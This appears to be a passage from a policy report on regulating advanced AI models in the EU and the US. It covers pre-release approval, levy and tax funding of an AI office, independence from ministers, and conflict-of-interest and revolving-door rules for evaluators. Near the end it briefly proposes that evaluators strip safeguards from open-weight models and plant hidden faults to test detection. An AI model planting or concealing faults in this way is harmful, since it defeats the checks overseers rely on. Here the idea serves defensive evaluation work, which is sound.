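The AI Now Institute doubted that approval would work for general-purpose models. It thought the FDA's method suited finished applications, which a regulator can test for their intended purpose, and that nobody could list all the possible harms of a general model in advance. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted approval at the model stage because a flaw in one model can spread to every product built on it. But a regulator does not have to foresee every use if it tests only for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The AI Act's duties for the most advanced models already concentrate on such dangers. Approving models is therefore more practical than the AI Now Institute suggested, provided that reliable tests exist.

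Later supporters have mostly proposed moving towards required approval in stages. *Certified Safe* (2024) favours approval but lists steps that governments should take first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that developers first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need permission to start. The EU's AI Act already requires notification and risk assessment. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026).

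Opponents of pre-approval argue that it would slow useful products without making them safer. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) prefers the American testing centre's cooperation with companies to the European system of duties and penalties, which it describes as adversarial. Cooperation may well teach officials more about how models work, but it also leaves them dependent on the companies' goodwill. The AI Act's power to demand access is meant to prevent that dependence.

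Events in the United States in 2026 gave both sides new evidence. In May, Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, said that the White House was considering a process for releasing models once they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). The June order was voluntary. But when Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them. Anthropic shut the models down because it had no other way to enforce the ban, and Fable was unavailable for weeks.

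The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes drug-style approval and predicts that it would lead to capture and political interference. Yet it judged this informal system worse than a formal one. The government had published no standard for a safe model and no expert evaluation, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to have the controls lifted. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that proposals for AI oversight rarely consider the regulator itself as a threat. Private negotiation lets officials punish one company or do a favour for another without explaining why. EMA makes both harder by publishing its opinions and letting companies request a re-examination.

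In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that would test models for up to 30 days before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, and later as a condition of selling in the United States. A leading developer was asking for something close to approval. He may have taken the dangers seriously, wanted predictable rules, or expected a review his company could easily pass. Who would set the standards and who would do the testing matter more than his motive.

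If developers needed the AI Office's approval, they would no longer benefit from delay. But each favourable decision would be worth far more to them, so they would have more reason to try to influence it. The office has so few staff that it would have to rely heavily on developers' own tests, and its approval would give those tests undeserved official authority.

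## How could AI oversight be paid for and governed independently?

An AI office that wants to rely less on developers' own tests needs more staff and more computers. The money for these can come from taxpayers, a fee for each evaluation, a levy that developers share regardless of what the office is deciding, or a mix of these. Anyone who controls the money could influence the office, and so could anyone who can appoint or overrule its head.

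Lexchin (2012), in *Models for financing the regulation of pharmaceutical promotion*, compared ways to pay for policing drug advertising and proposed three tests for a regulator's income. It should be stable, so that standards do not slip in a bad year; predictable, so that the regulator can plan; and independent of performance targets, which usually help the industry more than the public. Canada's drug regulator failed the last test at the time, because if its reviews ran more than 10% over the time allowed, it lost a matching share of the next year's fees, up to half.

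### Four ways to pay

| Way to pay | Influence it reduces | Influence it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Developers have no payments to withhold | Politicians can cut the budget, and developers can lobby them to do it |
| Fee per evaluation | Income grows with the workload, without a politician's consent | Developers become customers, and a large one can hurt the office by leaving |
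| Levy | No single decision changes the office's income | Whoever sets the total can squeeze the office, and a few payers may expect a say |
| Mix | Nobody can cut off all the money at once | The larger source can still dominate |

General taxation suits a body that protects everyone, and a €50 million office would cost each EU resident about 11 cents a year. But Lexchin warns that public funding can vary with the governing party's relationship with the industry, unless the government commits the money for several years. A developer that wants a weaker office can lobby for a smaller budget, which attracts less attention than lobbying for a weaker law.

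A fee per evaluation works for medicines because a company has to apply to EMA before it can sell a medicine, but AI developers don't have to apply to the AI Office. If evaluations were voluntary, as they are at the British and American institutes, developers could stop buying them. If the office chose which models to evaluate and charged the developers, it would earn more by opening more evaluations, and developers could argue in court that it had opened a case for the money. Lexchin sees a similar problem with relying on fines, which reward vigorous enforcement but leave a regulator with less income when it successfully deters violations.

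A levy separates the office's income from its decisions, because the office receives the same amount whether it fines a developer, clears it or never examines it. It also makes the companies that create the risks pay for the supervision. But someone still has to set the total, and the American drug fees show what can happen when the companies that pay help to negotiate it.

### Public money for the AI Office

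The EU budget pays for the AI Office, so no developer can directly threaten its income. The Commission and the EU's legislators control that income, and the 38 extra posts proposed for 2027 depend on them.

In June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for amendments to the AI Act that expand the office's role. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the office will have sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and will be able to carry out remote and on-site inspections. The amendments also require the Commission to give it adequate staff, money and technical resources.

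The promise of "adequate" resources doesn't specify an amount, and the Commission will judge for itself whether it has kept it. A developer that preferred a weak office would get one if the Commission kept finding more urgent things to spend money on. The promise would be stronger if the law set a minimum number of technical staff, or had the EU's Court of Auditors report regularly on whether the office has enough.

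The Commission has not been eager to charge companies instead. Germany and some members of the European Parliament lobbied for a supervisory fee under the Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of a few large technology companies, such as Alphabet and Meta. Foo reported for Reuters that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who is also responsible for the AI Office, said she had no plans for a fee despite the enormous volume of monitoring work, though she did not rule one out permanently. EU laws normally begin with a Commission proposal, so a levy on AI developers would need more support from the Commission.

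### The fee on large online platforms

The Commission does charge a levy under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on illegal content and other risks on online platforms. It supervises the largest platforms and search engines itself, meaning those that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month, and their owners pay for this. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the calculation:

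1. The Commission estimates what its supervision will cost in the following year.
2. It divides that sum among the services on its list, adjusting each share for the number of users and for how many days of the year the service was on the list.
3. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income, counting the profits of its whole group.
4. The other providers cover whatever the cap has taken off, in repeated rounds, until nothing remains.
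5. If the Commission spends more or less than it estimated, it corrects a later year's total.

Because the levy's total follows costs, the Commission earns nothing extra by adding a platform to the list and loses nothing by fining one. This is a clear improvement on EMA's annual fees, which grow with each medicine the agency helps to authorise. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, one of the platforms on the list, €120 million. The department funded by the levy was therefore willing to punish a company subject to it, though one fine does not prove that the levy has no influence.

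The income has also been reliable. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) states that providers owed €54.8 million in 2025 to cover the costs of 2026, and that all of them paid by the deadline. But the Commission spent only €42.6 million of the €58.2 million it had forecast for 2025, partly because 80 new staff arrived later than planned. The surplus of €15.7 million will reduce the estimate for 2027. A levy can therefore pay for specialists without ensuring that they arrive on time, and the AI Office has had the same difficulty with hiring.

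The EU budget paid another €3.6 million in 2025 for work that the fee is not allowed to cover, such as general policy guidance. Companies therefore paid about 92% of the cost of enforcing the law, almost exactly the share of EMA's budget that industry pays. The two systems look equally dependent on industry by this measure, but the percentages alone are not enough to compare them.

Some AI developers are already subject to the fee. The Commission listed ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and Google and Meta were already on the list. In January 2026 the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to investigate how X had deployed the chatbot Grok. OpenAI may therefore have to help pay for supervising ChatGPT as a search engine, while taxpayers fund the AI Office's supervision of the model behind it.

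### Three years of bills and eleven lawsuits

Meta and TikTok went to court over their first supervisory fees, for 2023. To compare the platforms, the Commission had estimated each one's monthly users with a single method, using data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb (*TikTok Technology v Commission*, General Court, 2025). In September 2025 the General Court annulled both fee decisions. It accepted the common method and the outside data (de la Vega, 2025, *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee*), but objected that the Commission had attached the method to the individual bills. A rule that applies to every payer belongs in a delegated act, a type of EU legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block.

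The companies still had to pay. The General Court found no error in that obligation, according to *Digital Services Act* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the two judgments. The General Court kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

The Commission appealed in Meta's case on 20 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*), and it also appealed in TikTok's. Both appeals concern which legal instrument the Commission should have used (MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026)). They were still pending at the end of March 2026, so the 12 months had not begun.

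Lawsuits over the fee have multiplied, and the Commission's report lists eleven pending cases, six of them against bills issued in 2025. The newer challengers include Google, Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that companies object to the user figures and to the use of group-wide profits. The objection to group-wide profits matters for AI too, because developers such as Google DeepMind belong to far richer groups. If courts allowed only the subsidiary's own profit to count, a group could reduce its share by choosing which company develops the models.

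The litigation has not interrupted the funding, mainly because the General Court kept the old decisions in effect, but it takes up lawyers whom the Commission could use elsewhere. Anyone designing an AI levy could avoid much of this by writing the basis for each payer's share into the law.

### New York's assessment on AI developers

New York has not done that. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, register with a new state office called DIGIT, and pay for its work. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) charges them "in pro rata shares" for all direct and indirect costs of administering the law, but does not specify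 what the shares are proportional to.

If developers paid per model, they could save money by releasing fewer models or by describing two as one. Shares based on total revenue would put most of the cost on companies such as Google that earn their money largely from other products. Equal shares would be simple but hardest on the smallest payers. New York already uses revenue to decide which developers pay. An earlier version of its law defined large developers by computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Under the final version, a new company with billions from investors but few sales pays nothing, even if its models are as dangerous as those of companies that pay.

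No large developer may develop, deploy or operate such a model in New York unless it has registered and paid. The fines are a weaker deterrent, at up to $1,000 a day plus an amount equal to the unpaid assessment, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). A year of maximum daily fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to pay.

DIGIT opened registration on 10 November 2026. It belongs to the New York Department of Financial Services, which supervises over 3,000 financial institutions and is funded entirely by assessments of this kind. The department is a sensible home for a small AI office because it knows how to run a levy and no AI developer provides much of its total income. Penalties go to the state's General Fund, so the department also has no financial reason to look for violations.

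New York also divides enforcement. DIGIT collects reports and assessments, but the state's attorney general brings the main lawsuits, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit for this work (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). If DIGIT became too friendly with the companies that pay for it, an elected official could still sue them. She might lack the evidence, though, because the law only requires DIGIT to consider passing incident reports to her.

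The assessment protects DIGIT from a state budget crisis but not from politics. The office reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints. It also faces federal opposition. President Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and a White House official told Newsday that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The levy that pays the office's salaries would not protect it if a court struck down the law that created it.

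### An office with five payers

Suppose an AI office costs €50 million a year, slightly less than the platform fee raised for 2026, and supervises five developers.

Under a fee per evaluation, each developer might pay for two evaluations a year at €5 million each, or €10 million in total. If Developer A then withdrew its models from the European market, the office would lose a fifth of its income, while its spending on salaries, software and rent would stay almost the same. At the average staff costs in the Commission's report on platform fees, €10 million pays for about 42 officials or 79 contract staff for a year, and the AI Office's two enforcement teams had only 71 people in mid-2026. Everyone at the office would know how much income it would lose if Developer A left. Developer A could also take away €5 million without leaving, by releasing one model that year instead of two.

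Under a levy with equal shares, the four remaining developers each pay €12.5 million instead of €10 million, and the office still receives €50 million. Developer A's threat to leave no longer puts the office's income at risk, though it may worry politicians who want its models in Europe. The other four now have a reason to complain about the office's costs, and the complaints would grow with each departure. If only two developers remained, each would owe €25 million.

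A cap like the one on the platform fee changes the result. In the table, the five developers have very different profits but equal shares before the cap, which limits each developer's payment to 0.05% of its profit.

| Developer | Annual profit | Most it may pay | Levy with all five | Levy after A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €60 billion | €30 million | €22 million | – |
| B | €40 billion | €20 million | €20 million | €20 million |
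| C | €12 billion | €6 million | €6 million | €6 million |
| D | €4 billion | €2 million | €2 million | €2 million |
| E | None (a loss) | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Total | | €58 million | €50 million | €28 million |

With all five paying, C, D and E cannot pay a full €10 million each, so A and B cover the €22 million shortfall. B reaches its cap, and A pays 44% of the office's budget. When A leaves, the others are already at their caps, so the office loses €22 million, more than twice what it would have lost under the fee per evaluation.

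Reassigning shares therefore protects an office only while the remaining payers have enough profit. If the cap is 0.05% of profit, a €50 million levy needs payers with a combined profit of at least €100 billion. The platform fee can meet this requirement because it covers more than 20 services, several owned by some of the world's most profitable companies. A levy on AI developers alone would have fewer payers, and young AI companies often lose money for years. Lawmakers could base the cap on revenue instead of profit, so that companies with large sales but no profit would still pay.

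### Combining a levy with public money

Even a better cap could fail if two large developers left at once, so a levy needs public money behind it. The EU budget could cover any shortfall in the year it occurs, and the Commission could recover the money through later levies, much as it already corrects its estimates of platform costs. Developers would then gain nothing by paying late or leaving suddenly. The office could also charge separately for optional services, such as advice on how to comply, provided this income stayed too small for the office to depend on.

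The industry share of mixed funding can grow over time, however, as EMA's did. Once a levy exists, finance ministers can easily save money by cutting the public share, and each cut looks harmless. The law should therefore fix the public share, or at least require legislators to vote openly on any reduction. Mixed funding also lets government and industry blame each other when the office runs short of money, whereas with a single funder it would be clear whom to ask for more.

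The total budget matters more than the exact proportions. If legislators set it for several years in advance, after hearing developers in public on the same terms as everyone else, neither the companies nor a single commissioner could use next year's budget as a threat. The EU already plans its spending in seven-year frameworks, and the next one starts in 2028. Because AI can change a lot in seven years, the law would need a review halfway through, perhaps with a rule that the review can raise the total but not lower it.

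### Distance from ministers

Even if these measures worked and no AI developer had any financial hold over the office, a developer could still appeal directly to the minister. Drug companies did roughly this in the Relenza case, although NICE did not depend on their fees. Rules that keep examiners away from industry are of little use if industry can reach whoever instructs the examiners. They may even make things worse by leading the public to stop scrutinising an office that looks independent.

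A commissioner has the minister's role at the AI Office. EU treaties bar commissioners from taking instructions from national governments or anyone else, which is more protection than most ministries have. But the commissioner, Virkkunen, also has the job of promoting a European AI industry, with advice from the chairman of Siemens. That could lead her to prefer a quiet settlement with a European developer, even without improper instructions.

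EU law already requires national data protection authorities to be completely independent, and the Court of Justice has enforced this requirement three times, in cases brought by the Commission. In 2010 it ruled against Germany, where regional governments supervised the authorities that checked private companies, partly because a government may favour companies that matter to its region's economy. In 2012 it ruled against Austria, where the authority's office was part of the Federal Chancellery and its staff were Chancellery officials. In 2014 it ruled against Hungary for ending its data protection supervisor's term early.

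These judgments rest on data protection law and do not bind the AI Office. Still, the Austrian arrangement looks a lot like the AI Office's position within a Commission department. The Commission would find it hard to explain why an authority that can fine a company over personal data needs more independence than one that can order the withdrawal of an AI model.

### A separate agency, or a fence inside the Commission

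The obvious remedy is a separate agency modelled on EMA, with its own staff, budget and director. The commissioner who promotes AI would no longer manage the people who investigate it. A developer with a complaint would have to argue with the agency's specialists, and the agency could defend its findings in public even when they embarrassed the Commission.

EU law limits the powers such an agency could hold. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's institutions may not delegate broad discretionary powers to outside bodies, although the Court of Justice relaxed this in 2014 and now allows agencies precisely defined powers. An AI agency could probably evaluate models and recommend measures, while the Commission kept the power to impose fines and order withdrawals, as it keeps the final decision on medicines. This division would weaken the agency less if it published its recommendations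 first, because the Commission would then have to overrule them publicly, exposing political influence that now leaves no trace.

The main arguments against a separate agency are the time it would take to set up and the staff it would lose. Legislators would need years to create one, and some specialists would leave during the move, when the AI Office has only just begun to enforce the law and already has too few staff. An agency that dealt only with AI could also grow closer to the few developers it oversees than a department with wider duties would, because the department's officials know other industries and have other career options. National governments could still exert political influence, since they usually sit on the management boards of EU agencies, and a government that favours a particular AI company would have a seat.

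The Commission could adopt several safeguards sooner, within its own structure. It could make different commissioners responsible for promoting AI and for enforcement. The head of enforcement could serve a single fixed term of, say, six years and be dismissible only for misconduct. Because this would also protect a head who turned out to be weak or too fond of the industry, the Commission should have to choose the person through an open competition. Any instruction from a commissioner to open, delay or close a particular case should be in writing and public, which would probably make such instructions rare.

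Courts can also protect the office's independence, but mainly against enforcement that is too harsh. A developer can challenge a fine or an order before the EU courts, which makes it harder for a politician to punish a company out of spite. Large companies have readily used this right to challenge the platform fees, even though the fees are tiny compared with their profits. But hardly anyone can sue because the office was too lenient. EU law allows lawsuits against an institution that fails to act, but a private person can normally bring one only over a decision that would have concerned them directly, so a safety campaigner cannot make the AI Office investigate a model. The office should therefore have to publish its reasons whenever it closes an investigation or takes no action on an alert from the scientific panel. The European Parliament, journalists and the Ombudsman could then examine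 those reasons even when no one can bring a court case.

A serious objection to this insulation is that ordering the withdrawal of a model that millions of people use at work is a political act, and voters can hold politicians responsible for it but not a director whom nobody can remove. Sometimes, too, a regulator becomes so close to its industry that only a minister or a parliament is strong enough to change it. These objections are convincing for general policy, such as which risks deserve most attention, how much to spend and what the law should require. They are much weaker for a single case, where the question is whether one developer's model meets the rules that politicians have already passed.

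## How could an AI office limit conflicts and keep its experts?

An AI office with secure funding and some independence from politicians would still have to decide whom to hire, what its staff may own and where they may work after they leave. Strict rules make officials harder to influence, but they can discourage the few people who understand the most advanced models from joining.

### The Ombudsman's checklist

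The European Ombudsman (2026), Teresa Anjinho, issued guidelines after her revolving-door inquiry. They cover the process of leaving, from a staff member's first plans for a new job to checks on their conduct afterwards. Although she wrote them for EU agencies and the AI Office is a Commission department, the same article of the Staff Regulations applies to staff who leave either, so the guidelines are a sensible checklist for the AI Office too.

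Most of the guidelines apply to the office rather than its staff. It should write down its procedure, consult the leaver's manager early, let the leaver comment on a draft decision and tell the new employer about any restrictions. It should also give leavers a list of any matters they may not work on, as the European Chemicals Agency already does in some cases. For an AI evaluator, the list should name the models concerned and state whether the ban covers their successors, because a developer may replace a model before the ban ends.

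None of this would deter a good candidate. Four other points in the guidelines presuppose skilled people who would take the job anyway:

- telling candidates before they join which later jobs the office may forbid;
- using the full range of restrictions, including cooling-off periods and outright bans;
- requiring staff to report a planned move, and then considering whether to cut off their access to files;
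- publishing where former senior staff go to work.

The European Ombudsman acknowledges that limits on later jobs can discourage people in law, finance or technology from working for the EU. In one of her cases, an agency barred someone from a new post for ten months. The AI Office's advertised contracts for 2027 initially last only a year, so under a similar ban, an evaluator leaving after that year could wait ten months to start her next job. Few engineers would accept that unless the office paid them during the wait.

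One clever feature of the ten-month ban was that it ran from the person's last access to sensitive information, not from the last day of work. If the AI Office did the same, an evaluator who reported job talks in January and lost her access at once would already have served five months of the ban when she left in June. Staff would then benefit from giving early notice. Otherwise they have good reason to keep quiet, since talks often fail and a manager may resent them. But cutting off access works only if a colleague can take over the case, which is far from certain in a team of 40.

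The guidelines do not address a weakness in the Commission's procedure. When a senior official wants to take an outside job, the personnel department seeks an opinion from the private office of the commissioner responsible. For the AI Office, that commissioner is Henna Virkkunen, who is also supposed to help European AI companies grow. An ethics committee with no role in AI policy would be a better judge of these requests.

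### Comparing the safeguards

Anjinho's guidelines deal only with departures. Rules on recruits, shares and advice have to come from elsewhere, mainly from EMA.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Cost in expertise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off on entry | Favouring a former employer | Low if it covers one company, high if it covers all | Indirect: American studies of advisers' ties disagree |
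| Cooling-off on exit | Favours for a future employer, use of inside knowledge | High if contracts are short | Mixed: patent examiners favoured future employers, securities lawyers on average did not |
| Ban on shares | Profiting from one's own decision | High for recruits whom companies paid in shares | Little research, but many regulators use it |
| Early notice of job talks | Handling a future employer's case | Low | EMA took a contract away from its legal head months before he joined the firm concerned |
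| Loss of file access | Taking fresh secrets to a new job | The leaver's last months of work | Some agencies do it, but nobody has measured the effect |
| Published decisions | Quiet exceptions | Low, with some loss of privacy | Outsiders can spot breaches only if they know the conditions |
| Monitoring of leavers | Broken conditions | None | Four of 15 EU agencies have rules for it |
| Declarations with checks | Hidden interests | Staff time | A 2009 audit found incomplete declarations at EMA |
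| Expert witnesses | Votes by people with a stake | Low, since the office still hears them | EMA uses them, but nobody has studied the results |
| Different people for advice and judgement | Defending one's own advice | High in a small office | EMA avoided any overlap in about nine evaluations out of ten |
| Published advice | Private concessions | Low, if secrets stay out | Demand for EMA's advice grew after it began publishing summaries |

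Most of this evidence shows only that a regulator can operate a safeguard, and hardly any shows that one changed a regulator's decisions. An AI office should therefore start with the safeguards that let it keep most of its expertise, because it would lose little if they turned out to be useless.

If an AI office lost ten people a year, about 20 former staff would be under two-year restrictions at any time. Monitoring them as the European Food Safety Authority does, with yearly searches and six-monthly reminders, would take 20 searches and 40 emails a year.

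The European Medicines Agency's published minutes record any restrictions on individual experts, according to its *Outcome of Public consultation on Policy 0044* (2025). The AI Office could do the same for its scientific panel at little cost. It already has a legal duty to prevent and manage the members' conflicts of interest, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* notes, and publishing the restrictions would let outsiders see whether it does.

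Anjinho wants agencies to publish the new jobs of all departing staff who held a key managerial role. In an AI office, this would miss some of the most important people, because a junior engineer who designed the office's secret tests may be more valuable to a developer than the engineer's manager. The office should therefore consider access to confidential material as well as rank when deciding whose moves to publish.

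An AI office could also check experts' declarations more thoroughly than EMA, which compares them with CVs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires its staff to clear share purchases and sales in advance and to have their brokers send it copies of account statements, which, unlike a CV, would reveal a forgotten shareholding.

### An evaluator who still owns shares

Suppose an engineer left Anthropic 14 months ago, in October 2025, and now wants to evaluate AI models for a public office. She still owns €300,000 of shares in the company, which listed on the stock market in November 2026. The four sets of rules below treat her differently. The EMA rules among them are applied here to AI developers instead of drug companies.

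| Rules | While she owns the shares | After she sells them |
|---|---|---|
| EMA's policy for experts | No role, except as an expert witness | May assess other developers' models at once, and Anthropic's from October 2028 |
| EMA's staff rules | May not hold the shares while employed | May work on other developers' models at once, and Anthropic's from October 2028 |
| AI Act's scientific panel | Must declare the job and the shares; the Commission decides | Must declare the job; the Commission decides |
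| EU Staff Regulations, which cover the AI Office | May not keep a holding that might impair her independence; the Commission decides | No fixed waiting period; the Commission decides |

Under the European Medicines Agency's Policy 0044, her current shares exclude her from all work for the agency, including work on other companies' products. The agency also counts stock options and restricted stock units (promises of shares that an employee receives later), which are common forms of pay at technology companies. After she sells everything, her old job would still bar her from discussions and votes on Anthropic's models until three years after she left, which is 22 months from now.

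The European Commission could appoint her to the scientific panel and let her keep the shares, appoint her with restrictions, or refuse her. The decision would depend largely on how it interpreted the ban on contracts with developers that could affect an expert's independence. Listed shares alone are probably not such a contract. An agreement under which Anthropic still owed her shares might be, as might a promise not to criticise the company.

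The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Miles Brundage as a member of the panel. He left OpenAI in October 2024 to work on AI policy outside the industry, so EMA's three-year restriction would bar him from work on OpenAI's models until October 2027. The Commission may have imposed a similar limit, but it does not have to publish one. Flexible rules are attractive in cases like his because few outsiders know as much about how a leading developer makes decisions.

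**The AI Office's own staff.** Article 11 of the Staff Regulations requires the Commission to examine a candidate's interests before hiring. The European Commission's *Rules for EU civil servants* tells staff to declare at once any interest in a business that could compromise their independence. Article 11a, in EUR-Lex's *Regulation No 31 (EEC), 11 (EAEC)* (2026), forbids officials to keep an interest in a company under their institution's authority if the kind or size of that interest might impair their independence. A €300,000 holding in a developer that the office supervises should count. But the law firm DALDEWOLF's *The Offici@l Legal newsletter 107* (2026) notes that the regulations do not define a conflict of interest, so two managers could disagree about a holding of €8,000. Once the engineer has sold her shares, no fixed rule prevents her from testing Anthropic's next model on her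 first day.

EMA's approach to the shares is the best of these. Excluding her only from work on Anthropic would not be enough, because the leading developers compete for the same customers. If she judged a Google model harshly, her Anthropic shares might rise. The Court of Justice applied similar reasoning in the Hopveus case, where an expert had worked on a rival drug.

However, EMA's ban on leading assessments of other medicines for the same condition would be too strict for AI. General-purpose models all do much the same job, so the same rule would stop most former developer employees from leading any evaluation. An AI office could instead let them lead evaluations of models from their former employers' rivals, alongside a second evaluator with no industry ties.

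No study shows whether three years is the right length for a ban. In EMA's consultation, one drug company wanted to bar experts permanently from leading on a former employer's products, while a health professionals' organisation feared that three years could exclude critical expertise. Companies may well favour long bans because these also restrict competitors' former staff.

A ban's effect on staffing depends more on its scope than its length. Suppose an office has 40 evaluators, ten of whom left a developer within the past three years, two from each of five companies. If each is barred only from evaluating a former employer's models, 38 evaluators remain available for each of those developers. If the ten are barred from all evaluations, only 30 remain. The narrower ban would exclude many evaluators only if most recruits came from the same company, so an AI office should hire from several.

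### Making it easier to sell

A share ban can still drive away candidates. Our engineer would give up any future gains and might owe a lot of tax. Newly listed companies often stop employees from selling for several months, and shares in unlisted developers can be hard to sell.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power plants, publishes a list of companies whose shares many of its staff may not own, so candidates know in advance which shares they would have to give up. US officials who have to sell can get a certificate that lets them postpone tax on the gain if they put the money into permitted investments such as diversified funds. EU member states set their own taxes on such gains, so the AI Office could not offer this by itself.

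EU law now requires bank supervisors to follow independence rules, including declarations of interests, limits on trading and cooling-off periods, according to the European Banking Authority (2026). The authority's new guidelines set a common procedure for selling holdings that may cause conflicts. They also set criteria for how long a cooling-off period should last where national law goes beyond the minimum, as *The EBA publishes its final Guidelines on supervisory independence* explains. Lawmakers chose fixed minimum standards even though banks also compete with their supervisors for specialists. The guidelines are too recent to show whether recruitment has suffered.

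The AI Office could give recruits six months to sell their shares, the time EMA allows staff who inherit shares, and keep them off all evaluations until they do. Meanwhile, they could build testing tools that do not favour any developer.

### Pay, contracts and nationality

In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler argued that a government should pay law enforcers enough to make losing the job costly, which gives them more reason to refuse bribes. The argument is weaker for subtle leniency, which rarely gets anyone dismissed, but good pay also makes jobs in industry less attractive. A public office cannot match a developer that offers a million dollars a year, but it can try to pay enough that specialists who like the work do not have to leave to support a family.

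The UK's AI Security Institute uses allowances to pay for scarce skills without raising the salaries of every civil servant at the same grade. Its job advert *Expression of Interest- Red Team* offers mostly between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, outside the usual pay framework for government technologists. At the lowest listed level, £39,850 is basic salary and the remaining £25,150 to £35,150 is a "technical allowance". The institute has not fully solved the problem of pay, since another advert, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, seeks someone to make progress on senior pay and technical allowances.

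The institute also needed to hire quickly. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a pilot that allowed exceptions to the normal hiring rules. The Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, publishes every exception it approves for senior posts, and has since extended the approach to other organisations. An AI office could similarly allow an exception to its conflict-of-interest rules when it needs a particular person, and publish that exception.

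Britain's AI Security Institute has attracted specialists with better pay and faster hiring, and it has more than 100 technical staff. But its experience does not show that good pay lets an office do without people from industry, because several of its leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was instead chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. No one has published a comparison of how former industry staff and their colleagues judge models.

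Nationality rules deprive the AI Office of expertise without making it more independent. The AI Security Institute sponsors visas for foreign specialists, while the AI Office turns them away. The Commission already lets people from outside the EU and its closest partner countries fill up to a fifth of the scientific panel that advises it. EU employment rules also allow exceptions to the citizenship requirement for contract staff. Using these exceptions would widen the pool of candidates more safely than relaxing the rules on owning shares.

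Longer contracts would help too. A six-year contract would cost little more than a one-year contract with five extensions, and an evaluator would not have to look for her next job while judging the models of companies that might hire her. It would also make a ten-month ban at the end easier to accept.

### Expertise without industry ties

Nuclear regulation suggests that a public body can train many of its own experts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs a training centre in Tennessee with full-scale simulators of reactor control rooms, where inspectors can practise on accidents they will probably never see. It also stations inspectors at power plants and moves them after at most seven years, partly to keep them from growing too close to the operators. The US Navy, which runs its own reactors, is another source of people who know the technology but have not worked for a power company.

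An AI office could build something similar around open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Evaluators could remove a model's safeguards, plant a hidden fault and check whether their colleagues' tests find it, without asking a developer for access. An evaluator who has done this can tell when a developer's safety report omits an important test. Evaluators would still need access to the most capable closed models, which may behave differently.

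This work needs computing power that does not come from the companies the AI Office supervises. The EU co-owns a network of public supercomputers, and a reserved share of their time could provide it. The office would keep this capacity even if its experts left for industry after two years.

Universities already supply much of the independent expertise. Ten of the 60 panel members are affiliated with ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. A post split equally between a university and the AI Office could keep such people longer than a panel that meets occasionally.

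The European Medicines Agency (EMA) would not allow its regular staff to hold joint posts with universities. It treats current work for a research organisation, apart from lectures and teaching, as incompatible with employment, because universities and hospitals also submit applications. A separate decision covers visiting and collaborating experts and staff on loan from national authorities (European Medicines Agency, *Decision of the Executive Director*, 2025). Few universities build general-purpose models, so an AI office could allow joint posts and keep each academic away from models that their own university helped to develop. Company grants to the academic's research group would be a more serious problem, though public computing time would make those grants less necessary.

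Countries could also pool their evaluators. If the AI Office, the British institute and several national authorities lent each other staff, the engineer from Anthropic could test Google's models in Brussels while a British colleague who had never worked for Anthropic tested Anthropic's models there. Pooling would also make it easier to assign advice and judgement to different people, and to have two teams assess the same model, as EMA does.

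The weakness of a pool of national AI evaluators is that each country would bring its own ethics rules. National medicines agencies are responsible for the conflicts of interest of staff who work on EMA's assessments in their home countries. Anjinho found a similar mix among agency board members, many of whom answer to national rules. The pool would need common minimum rules on shares, former employers and later jobs. Otherwise, developers would have reason to prefer evaluators from the most lenient country.

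### Would strict rules leave the office ignorant?

If an AI office adopted every rule in the comparison at full strength, it would turn away engineers who wanted to keep their shares, bar the rest from their old field for three years and then delay their next job. Its evaluators would mainly be officials from other departments and academics who had never trained one of the largest models. They might not notice when a developer's safety report left out an awkward test, and they would have to ask the developer about anything they did not understand.

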